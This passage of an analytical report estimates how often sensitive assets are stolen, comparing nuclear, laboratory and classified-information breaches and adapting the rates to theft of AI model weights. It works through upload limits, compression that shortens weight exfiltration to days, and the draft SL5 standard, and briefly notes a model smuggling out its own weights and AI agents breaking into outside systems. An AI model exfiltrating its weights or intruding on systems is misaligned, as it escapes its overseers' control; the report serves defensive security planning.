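The risk from repeated attacks depends on what the 6% represents. If each attack independently has a 6% chance of success, ten attacks on the same plant have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead 6% of plants have a gap that always lets attackers through and the rest have none, ten attacks on a randomly chosen plant still have only a 6% chance, but a plant with the gap would fail every time until someone closed it. According to one of the Pentagon's test reports, the programme had corrected only one of 20 previously identified vulnerabilities,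 and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

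## Insider, accidental and external causes compared

Unrepaired flaws help every kind of attacker, but most precautions work against only one cause of breach. For example, gate guards don't prevent accidents such as a torn glove, and background checks don't stop outside hackers. Before applying one field's breach rate to another, an analyst needs to know what share of the breaches accidents, insiders and outsiders each caused.

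### The counts side by side

The table groups the counts from the three fields by level on the severity scale. It combines the top two levels, theft and theft with consequences, because many records don't show what happened to the stolen material. Escaped microbes count as losses because they left containment without anyone taking them.

| Severity | Record | Accidental | Insider | External | Unknown |
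|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Break-ins at Pelindaba and Y-12 | – | – | 2 | – |
| Internal exposure | Releases at registered American laboratories, four years | 303 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal exposure | Infected USB stick on classified networks, 2008 | – | – | 1 | – |
| Loss | American laboratories, 2018, 2023 and 2024 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | Sverdlovsk, Beijing, Pirbright and Lanzhou | 4 | – | – | – |
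| Loss | Three mislaid nuclear items, and the Minot warheads | 4 | – | – | – |
| Loss | Signal chat, 2025 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Theft | Dangerous microbes and toxins, United States | – | 1 alleged | 1 suspected | 0 |
| Theft | Weapon-usable nuclear material | – | At least 5 | 0 known | Up to 13 |
| Theft | Cleared American spies and leakers, 1990–2015 | – | 37 people | – | – |
| Theft | Ten prized secrets that got out | – | 6 | 3 | 1 |
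| Theft | OPM, SolarWinds, the Microsoft key and Salt Typhoon | – | – | 4 | – |

A dash means that the cause can't apply or that the record excludes it, as the spy database excludes foreign hackers. The laboratory losses cover 2018, 2023 and 2024, which have published explanations. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs* reproduces official figures for 2018, when the FBI found no link to crime in any of eight losses. The Federal Select Agent Program attributed all eight losses in 2023 and eight of the nine in 2024 to record-keeping.

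Accidents make up almost the whole laboratory record, including in Canada. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports 361 exposures between 2016 and 2022 and no confirmed thefts. The only reported theft turned out to be a student's threat to steal something. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that laboratory accidents are the most common type of event worldwide, but think it much less likely that they are the most worrying.

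All five thefts of weapon-usable nuclear material with a known culprit involved an insider. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) argues that the other 13 probably did too, because nobody noticed the material being taken. That is plausible, but five cases are few. Even if insiders were involved in only 55% of such thefts, there would be a 5% chance that all five known cases involved one. If all 18 thefts involved insiders, the same calculation would give 85% instead of 55%.

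Insiders also caused six of the nine prized-secret failures with a known cause, though the 95% interval for that share runs from 30% to 93%.

Whether outsiders commit most large digital thefts seems to depend on the network. Outsiders carried out all seven operations against Google, RSA, the F-35 contractors, OPM, Microsoft, the telephone companies and SolarWinds' customers. But three insiders, Manning, Snowden and Schulte, committed the largest known thefts of classified files. Because these are famous cases rather than a representative sample, they don't show how often insiders or outsiders are responsible. They do suggest that insiders are the main remaining danger once a network is cut off from the internet.

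### What makes each cause more likely

Accidents increase with the amount of handling. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, found 262 exposures per 1,000 licences at public health laboratories and 157 at hospitals. Private companies averaged fewer than 12 over the preceding eight years. Two-thirds of the 2024 incidents happened during microbiology work, and three-quarters of the people affected were technicians. A licence permits work with a microbe but doesn't measure how much work is done, so much of the gap between sectors probably comes from how often staff open live cultures. Some of it may come from how readily they report exposures.

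Insider breaches increase with the number of people who have access and with whatever turns some of them against their employer. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. The study had no comparison group, so any estimate of how much such events raise the risk depends on how common they are among all employees. If 20% of all employees had one in the same period, those employees were 46 times as likely as the others to commit sabotage, compared with about 12 times as likely if 50% did.

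Grievance is probably a weaker guide to theft than to sabotage. Most of the people in Herbig's latest group spied mainly for money or out of loyalty to another country or cause. Schulte had grievances at the CIA, so he fits the saboteurs' pattern better than most spies do.

More valuable targets attract more external attacks, and a larger budget helps attackers succeed. The SolarWinds intruders went further into the networks of only about 0.6% of the customers that had installed their infected update. They could have entered many more and evidently picked the ones they wanted. Each extra employee also gives an attacker another person to trick.

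These differences can change the ranking of the causes from one setting to another. Suppose a site has a yearly hazard of 2% from accidents, 0.5% from insiders and 0.5% from outsiders. A second site does half as much handling, gives twice as many people access and attracts ten times as many attacks. If each hazard changes in proportion, the second site faces 1% from accidents, 1% from insiders and 5% from outsiders. Its total is 7% instead of 3%, and its main danger is outsiders rather than accidents.

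### Mistaken assumptions about insiders

Bunn and Sagan list ten mistakes that organisations make about insiders, using cases from banks, casinos, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units as well as nuclear sites. One is assuming that background checks solve the problem. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at Luch for many years before he began taking uranium. Most of the offenders Jaros and colleagues studied also seem to have turned only after they were hired.

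Another mistake is to forget that insiders can study the defences. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he avoided posts that required a polygraph.

The evidence on warning signs is more mixed. In the sabotage study, 97% of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues before they acted. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, the figure was 39%. Angry saboteurs may be easier to spot than people who steal quietly. Warning signs can also come from people who never attack their workplace. Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants and told colleagues about his militant views. None of them seems to have reported him, but Bunn and Sagan mention no attempt by him to damage a plant.

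The list comes almost entirely from failures, which limits its use in forecasting. If nine in ten breached organisations had ignored warnings, nine in ten organisations that were never breached might have ignored them too. The guide is good evidence of how insiders succeed, but a developer that makes several of the listed mistakes can't use it to calculate how much more likely a breach becomes.

### When extra guards add risk

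The political scientist Scott Sagan had earlier questioned the obvious remedy of hiring more guards. In Sagan (2004), *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned that adding backup to a security system can make it less secure. He described three ways this can happen:

- **Common-mode error:** the addition brings a fault that defeats the whole system, such as a guard who is a thief.
- **Social shirking:** each guard leaves the work to the others.
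- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected take more risks.

In one database cited by Bunn and Sagan, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Bunn and Sagan also describe how India reinforced Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security in 1984 against attack from outside. Two of her own guards, one of them recently added, killed her that October.

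A simple model with invented numbers shows when an extra guard stops helping. In the model, outsiders attack a site in 5% of years, each guard independently misses an attacker 20% of the time, and each guard has a 0.1% chance a year of stealing something.

| Guards | Outsider gets past them all | A guard steals | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
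| 3 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.008% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The fourth guard does more harm than good. The best number would be higher if attacks were more frequent or guards less observant, so we can't conclude from the argument that any real site has too many guards. Bunn made much the same reply in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He added other ways new guards could backfire, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team, and found some evidence for them in interviews about American plants after 2001. But he concluded that neither his arguments nor Sagan's ruled out a substantial benefit from more guards.

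*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a generic security system. Common-mode error made the added guards backfire and shirking made the problem worse, but overcompensation did neither. The simulation supports the logic of the first two mechanisms, but it can't measure how often they occur.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sagan's argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresees, and the systems are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices add parts, and so create more possible interactions.

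Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few failures. They studied operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited the low failure rate to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of treating small errors as warnings. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

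Several of the breaches already described fit Perrow's theory badly, because they look more like neglect than unforeseeable interaction. Plutonium leaked at Thorp for eight months, so there was ample time to intervene. At Pirbright, organisations on the site knew the drains were old and had argued about who should pay for them. The Beijing SARS infections came from one unchecked step. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* similarly reports that procedural errors by staff accounted for 69% of the laboratory incidents in a worldwide survey covering 2000 to 2021.

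The record of the Army's BSL-4 laboratories, with three possible exposures in 11,011 entries, better supports the Berkeley researchers' theory. But that theory is mainly about accidents, whereas a thief looks for checks that people have stopped making. Both theories are also hard to refute. If a site has a clean record, Perrow's supporters can say that the accident hasn't happened yet. If it has an accident, supporters of high reliability can say that the organisation wasn't reliable after all.

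Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. He blamed the limits of organisations in general rather than incompetence.

### How Y-12's defences failed together

The Y-12 break-in of July 2012 is a good test of these explanations because investigators examined it within days. The Department of Energy (DOE) planned to spend about $150 million on security there that year. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), three activists still cut through three fences around the uranium store before any guard saw them.

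The alarms worked. One officer checked them using a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow, and didn't notice the activists in the picture. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance, since workers often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

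A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of order for about six months. Y-12, unlike a sister plant in Texas, hadn't classed its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. Routine tests checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. Maintenance staff were also busy installing an $85 million security upgrade, so the backlog of repairs grew.

Managers tried to make up for broken cameras by sending guards to check every alarm. But according to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Since intrusions were no more frequent than before, each alarm was only about a tenth as likely to be real. The guards got used to ignoring the alarms, so they no longer made up for the broken cameras.

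Layers of defence that fail for the same reason give much less protection than they seem to. Four independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every 10,000 attempts. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared problem disables all four, such as guards ignoring alarms they no longer believe, they would all fail in about one of every 100 attempts.

False alarms, broken cameras and tired guards interacted much as Perrow described. But the activists moved slowly and managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, so people had time to prevent the breach. The contract structure made prevention less likely, because one company ran the equipment and another the guards, and federal officials believed they couldn't order repairs as long as a substitute measure was in place.

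Y-12's ratings were high, so nobody would have predicted the failure from them, but such ratings could be manipulated. Bunn and Sagan recount that in earlier years the guard company had told its officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The company collected $2.2 million in bonuses for its results. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, weeks after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle. A success rate from staged attacks is therefore worth little unless the organisers have kept the plan from the defenders.

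### Whether reforms reduced breaches

None of the three fields has a before-and-after breach rate for two-person rules, which require two people to be present for a sensitive act. About 10% of the insider crimes in one database were conspiracies, so even a perfectly enforced rule might remove only 90% of them, a tenfold reduction. Some lone thieves would probably also find a partner if they needed one, which would make the reduction smaller. If one cleared person in 100,000 turns thief each year, the rule would cut the risk 100,000-fold only if the second thief were chosen independently, and thieves recruit each other.

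Outsiders can also force both people to cooperate. At the Northern Bank in Belfast, two managers had to open the vault together. In 2004 robbers took the managers' families hostage and stole £26 million.

The evidence on inventories is better. American laboratories reported 64 losses of select agents in 2007–2010 and 38 in 2015–2018, even though the definition of a loss had become broader. If the rate had stayed constant, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 100 times. A fall in the number of registered laboratories may explain part of it. Nearly all the later losses were clerical, so the drop is moderate evidence that bookkeeping improved. It isn't evidence about theft, since there were no thefts throughout.

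Canada's rate of laboratory exposures fell from 9.4 per 100 licences in 2018 to 3.7 in 2022. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* suggests that follow-up investigations may have led laboratories to improve their written procedures. But Tran and colleagues report that the rate rose again to 6.2 in 2023 and 6.8 in 2024, above its 2016 level.

AIP, the publisher of *Physics Today*, reports a long-term decline in incidents involving nuclear material, which the IAEA links to better detection, reporting and international cooperation. Better detection and reporting alone should raise the count, so the decline is mildly encouraging. But spending does not guarantee improvement. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, which draws on a 2015 audit, reports that Y-12's systems still needed "extensive reengineering" after the site had spent more than $50 million on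 new security equipment.

The vetting of laboratory staff introduced after the anthrax letters has had no measurable effect on theft. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 4,210 applications for access and refused 18 people, mostly because of immigration status or criminal convictions. There was one alleged theft in the six years before the new rules and none in the 20 recorded years since. That difference could be due to chance, because if the rules had made no difference, a single theft in those 26 years would have had a 23% chance of falling in the first six.

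Some of the fall in known spying and leaking by people with clearances must have come before the vetting reforms that followed 2001. In the 1980s there were five new offenders a year. Even if all 37 who started after that decade had done so by the end of 2001, the rate from 1990 to 2001 would have been only 3.1 a year.

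## How guarding a file differs from guarding a pathogen or a metal

An analyst must adjust breach rates from laboratories, nuclear sites and secret programmes before applying them to model weights, because a file behaves differently from a vial or a can of uranium. Each difference changes the number of attempts a year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) or the share of thefts discovered (d). A lower d makes the recorded rate of theft fall further below the true rate, without making theft more common.

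The adjustments also depend on which rate they start from. Spies have always been able to copy documents, so a rate for clearance holders, unlike one for laboratories or nuclear plants, already includes the effect of copying.

### Copies, networks and distance

When Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from the Luch institute, he reduced its stock. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so taking inventory cannot reveal the theft. The CIA learned that its hacking tools had been stolen only when WikiLeaks announced it. Copying therefore lowers d, though perhaps by less than it seems, since inventories are also poor at revealing small thefts of microbes or metal.

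A thief of model weights also needs to succeed only once, because one copy is a complete model. All the deliberate nuclear thefts that Bunn counted yielded, in total, too little material for one bomb. Microbes are more like weights, because one vial can seed any number of cultures. It helps the developer that the thief needs nearly the whole file, since half a set of weights is worth little. John Walker, by contrast, could sell cipher keys a month's worth at a time.

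To earn money from a model, a developer has to run it for customers on many machines. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how this work is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and sites in several regions, whereas training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tighter control. A laboratory, by contrast, gains nothing by keeping its anthrax in ten buildings. If each of ten sites independently had a 1% chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 9.6%.

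Thieves have to send somebody to the building to steal a vial or a fuel rod, but they can steal a file from a networked computer while working in a country that won't extradite them, and try again after each failure. Only one of the American select agent programme's notifications to the FBI in 2024 concerned a suspected phishing email. Attempts (A) are almost certainly more common for weights than for microbes or metal, but outsiders can only guess how much more common, because they rarely see a count of serious attempts.

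AI companies also change faster than most guarded sites. A company that gives 200 people access in one year, 400 in the next and 800 in the third accumulates 1,400 person-years of exposure, compared with 600 if the number had stayed at 200. New software brings new flaws, so a few years without a breach are weaker evidence about next year than they would be at a plutonium store that has had the same doors for decades.

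### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a model's weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, whereas a month's cipher keys fit in a pocket. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt suggested in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that developers could take advantage of the weights' size by limiting the total amount of data their servers send out. With a low enough limit, even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers couldn't get the weights out, while customers would still receive their answers.

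The time a theft takes is

days = size of the file / (daily limit × share of the limit the thief can use)

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use a version of this formula and add a fixed chance, q, that the defender discovers the theft on any given day. The chance of finishing the theft undiscovered is then (1 − q)^days. They assume a model like GPT-4 is 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes.

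Suppose a site sends about ten pages of text a day to each of 10 million customers. At 30 kilobytes per customer, that makes 300 GB a day, and the developer sets the limit at that amount. Suppose also that q is 1%.

| Share of the limit the thief can use | Data per day | Full-size file: time, and chance of finishing undiscovered | File shrunk 16-fold: time, and chance of finishing undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
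| 10% | 30 GB | 120 days, 30% | 7.5 days, 93% |
| 1% | 3 GB | 1,200 days, under 0.001% | 75 days, 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 GB | 12,000 days, practically nil | 750 days, 0.05% |

The last column reflects Brown and colleagues' finding that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the file at least 16-fold with little loss, which could shorten a theft from months to days. They tested this on models much smaller than frontier ones, so the factor for a frontier model is uncertain. A cautious developer would use the last column to set its limit.

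The limit also has to be high enough to deliver what customers are buying. If each customer also receives one 3-megabyte image a day, the limit has to be about 100 times higher, and each time in the table drops to about a hundredth, so the 75 days become 18 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a limit under which someone could extract the weights in ten hours would clearly not be enough.

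*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes lowering the limit on outgoing data by compressing the model's replies, since text compresses much better than weights. The most capable model might send only a few bits at a time to a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full answer.

Weights can leave a data centre either through its internet connection or on a physical device, as *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so it mainly reduces p for outsiders. A little evidence suggests that size matters in practice. The CIA thought Joshua Schulte had probably not taken one folder of several terabytes, partly because it was harder to export. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described the company's own traffic limits as preliminary.

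### Accidents, logs, encryption and age

A file can't escape by infecting a worker or drifting out through a missing filter, so the American laboratories' rate of 0.36 releases per entity-year should not be used in an estimate for weights. Weights can still get out by accident, for example if someone leaves a copy on an unprotected server.

A computer can record every time somebody opens a file, which should raise d. No freezer records every time somebody takes a drop from a vial. But logs help only if somebody reads them and a thief can't delete them the way Schulte did at the CIA.

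Hardware can also keep the weights encrypted except while a chip is computing with them, so an attacker who controls the rest of the computer gets only scrambled data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats stronger protection of this kind as a research goal, because today's trusted hardware isn't secure enough for the most sensitive national security uses. For now, it justifies only a small reduction in p.

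Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but a frontier model may have better rivals within months. This lowers A for older models, at least among thieves who want to compete commercially. It also makes slow thefts less worthwhile, because a model that took 1,200 days to extract would be more than three years old by the end.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, combine many of these measures in a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft is aimed at RAND's top class of attacker, OC5, meaning the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips:

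- The network for developing and running protected models has no connection to outside networks.
- The weights stay in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media.
- AI chips encrypt the data passing between them, deny the host computer access to sensitive memory and resist tampering.
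- Rooms follow American rules for handling sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices.
- At least two vetted people are present at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval.

The draft also requires continuous checks on the chips, with logs that reveal any tampering.

An isolated network can't serve the public, so a developer can't claim this level of protection for a model it sells online. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more inside the company than to customers. RAND's 2026 study of SL5 data centres would allow limited connectivity, so specialists haven't settled how much isolation SL5 needs.

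The draft leaves other questions open, including what the outgoing limit should be. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet the draft's requirements because their memory protection depends on the host's processor, and commercial designs generally don't aim to withstand physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. They count a model that smuggles out its own weights as a kind of insider rather than an accidental breach, but leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

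The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. Until someone has run an SL5 site for some time, any estimate of its breach rate will rest on judgement.

### What inspectors add

Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer can certify its buildings. Experience in other industries suggests that such certificates deserve limited trust. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared how American regulators and industry bodies make companies adopt security measures. Three of its cases are below.

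| | Nuclear plants | Chemical plants | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safeguards attached to an operating licence | 18 security goals, which each site plans how to meet | Some fixed rules, plus each organisation's own risk assessment |
| Checks | Compulsory reports, with inspections aimed at sites with repeated or serious problems | Government review of each site's plan | Self-assessment, random audits and reports of breaches |
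| Sanctions | Fines, or suspension or loss of the licence | Orders to fix problems, until the legal authority expired in 2023 | Fines, a public list of large breaches and, in the worst cases, prison |

Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, including a lack of basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon also relied on contractors to vouch for their own computer security, and in 2019 auditors found that some hadn't even set up a second login step.

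This affects how much credit an announced measure should get. Suppose a measure would cut p tenfold if it worked, but there is a 30% chance that it isn't working at all. The expected p is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1, or 37% of its original value, which is less than a threefold reduction.

Mitch and colleagues found that AI had no widely accepted technical standards for security, no regulator with legal power to enforce them, and no obvious penalty to threaten companies with. A nuclear operator can't run a plant without a licence, but AI developers had no comparable licence to lose. An industry body might also struggle to enforce standards. Not every electricity company complied with that industry's voluntary standards, and Congress gave the body behind them enforcement powers in 2005. One advantage for AI is that an inspector would have only a few frontier developers to watch, compared with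 more than a million organisations under the health rules.

Breach rates from the nuclear industry and from laboratories that handle select agents come from sites with outside inspectors, so they are probably too low for an AI developer without any. The study by Mitch and colleagues can't show how much too low, because they had too little public data to tell which system produces the best security and interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

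### The adjustments together

| Difference | Acts on | Starting from laboratories or nuclear sites | Starting from classified information | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying leaves the original in place | d | Recorded rate is further below the true rate | No change | High |
| One copy is the whole model | Which thefts count | Raises the rate for metal, little change for microbes | Lowers it slightly, since part of a file is worth little | Moderate |
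| Weights sit on many networked machines | A and p | Raises | Raises, if the comparison is with isolated networks | High |
| Attackers can work from abroad | A | Raises | Little change | High |
| Staff and software change quickly | Exposure and p | Raises | Raises | Moderate |
| No outside inspector | p and d | Raises | Raises | Moderate |
| Limits on outgoing data | p | Lowers | Lowers | High with a tight limit; no effect without one |
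| Files can't infect anyone or spill | Accidents | Removes most of them | No change | High |
| Complete access logs | d | Recorded rate is closer to the true rate | Little change | Low |
| Encryption in hardware | p | Lowers | Little change | Low with today's chips |
| Models lose value with age | A | Lowers | Lowers slightly | Moderate |

There is no measurement of how much any of these differences changes the rate of theft. Arbitrarily doubling the nuclear theft rate for each of the five differences that raise it would give a figure 32 times higher. Some of the differences also overlap, since attackers can work from abroad largely because the machines are networked. It is safer to start from the field that needs the fewest adjustments, which for deliberate theft is classified information, because its record already includes copying and foreign attackers.

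### Ideas that leave in a conversation

The large size of model weights helps protect them from theft, but it doesn't protect the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. They warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away the shorter ones. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

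They list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as drawing researchers into talking about their work, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder and exploiting what former employees know. The 20 experts they consulted rated several as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because defenders make mistakes. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its researchers need the insights to do their jobs. The main defence is therefore to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the highest of their five levels, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

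Weights and training methods are also useful to different thieves. Anyone with suitable chips can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though they can reuse it for later models. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. A rival who obtained a developer's methods could therefore save a great deal of computing power.

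A leak of insights doesn't count as weight theft. It more closely resembles the case of Klaus Fuchs, who passed on what he knew about the atomic bomb. Schulte copied an archive, so his case is a better guide to the theft of weights.

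## What AI developers' own record shows

AI developers have lost trade secrets to an employee, design details to a hacker and source code through their own mistake. By early December 2026, no theft of weights from a leading closed model (one whose developer doesn't release the weights) had become public. The table lists the main publicly known breaches, except those that exposed only customers' details.

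| Date | Developer | What got out or lay open | Kind | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta | The LLaMA model | Weights | Insider, probably |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Compressed copy of an older model | Weights | Insider, at a customer |
| 2022–2023 | Google | Chip and data-centre designs | Secrets | Insider |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of its technology | Secrets | External |
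| 2020–2023 | Microsoft | Passwords, keys and internal messages | Secrets | Accidental |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Chat logs and keys | Secrets | Accidental |
| 2025 | xAI | Confidential files | Secrets | Insider, alleged |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Information about an unreleased model | Secrets | Accidental |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code | Code | Accidental |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | An internal code repository | Code | External, by bounty hunters |
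| Spring 2025 | xAI | A key to unreleased models | Use only | Accidental |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Use only | External |

### The weights that leaked

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the full set on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The most likely source is an approved recipient, so the table lists the case as a probable insider breach.

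In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed how good it was. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

RAND was probably referring to these leaks when it counted at least one, and arguably two. In both cases the developer had already sent the file to outsiders, so the leaker didn't have to get past the developer's defences. Calculating a leak rate for models shared this way would require dividing by the number of recipients, and there is no public list of them.

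OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand out the weights of their best models like this, but they run them partly in data centres that other companies own, where technicians can physically reach the machines. Those technicians have less access than Mistral's customer had, because they would still have to extract the file from a system meant to keep it from them.

### Secrets and code

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. During the same period, he was involved with two technology companies in China. Google didn't learn how much he had taken until around the end of 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

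Ding took material he could access through his job, as did most of the offenders in the clearance records, and he went unnoticed for more than a year and a half. His case is good evidence that a determined insider can get documents out of a leading AI developer. It is weaker evidence that an insider could take weights, because they are far larger and fewer people can access them.

A second insider case is only an allegation. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

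In early 2023, an outside hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took design details from staff discussions of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker apparently didn't reach training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

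Several of the accidents were simple configuration errors. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two at Anthropic in March 2026. One revealed information about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview earlier than planned, and the other exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The security company Wiz found the open data stores at Microsoft and DeepSeek. Microsoft's had been open for about three years, long enough for an intruder to have used the passwords in it.

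In June 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, reached an internal OpenAI code repository in under 72 hours. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets" (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). The researchers reported the problem on 24 June, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours.

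Hacktron's work was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), which makes it closer to a mock attack than to a theft. But bounty hunters who find nothing rarely announce it, so this one success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hacktron's team spent less than $3,000 on the AI model that helped them. That budget fits RAND's second-lowest class of attacker, individual professional hackers, although Hacktron had three skilled people rather than one. SL3 security should keep such attackers away from a developer's weights. Hacktron reached code and not weights, so its success doesn't contradict an SL3 rating, but it shows that the surrounding company network was easier to enter than the rating might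 suggest.

Hacktron's first version of the attack, on 23 June, didn't work against OpenAI. The team got in on 24 June, using a Claude model that Anthropic had released that day. An attempt had evidently become more likely to succeed overnight, even though OpenAI's defences hadn't changed. Forecasts that assume a constant hazard therefore fit this field poorly, because attackers' tools can improve that fast.

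OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In November it raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A larger reward gives hackers more reason to report a flaw instead of selling it, though a rival state could still outbid OpenAI.

### Using a model without holding it

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used several of its models without authorisation, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The fullest account is in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report Anthropic published that August. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that they had taken no weights or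 customer data.

The contractors had permission to use a vendor's platform but not the model, so this counts as an external breach, with an insider's position as the second cause. Use and possession need separate columns because Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access as soon as it knew about them, but that would not have stopped them from using the model if they had already copied the weights.

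xAI had a milder case in 2025, when an employee accidentally published a key that gave access to unreleased models. The key kept working for about two months, but there is no public evidence that anyone misused it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both report that AI agents have broken into outside systems. A developer's own models could therefore be a new kind of insider.

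### Why distillation is not weight theft

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, not its weights. The distilled model has its own weights, which may differ from the target's in number and arrangement. It imitates the target on the kinds of prompts the distiller chose and may do much worse on others.

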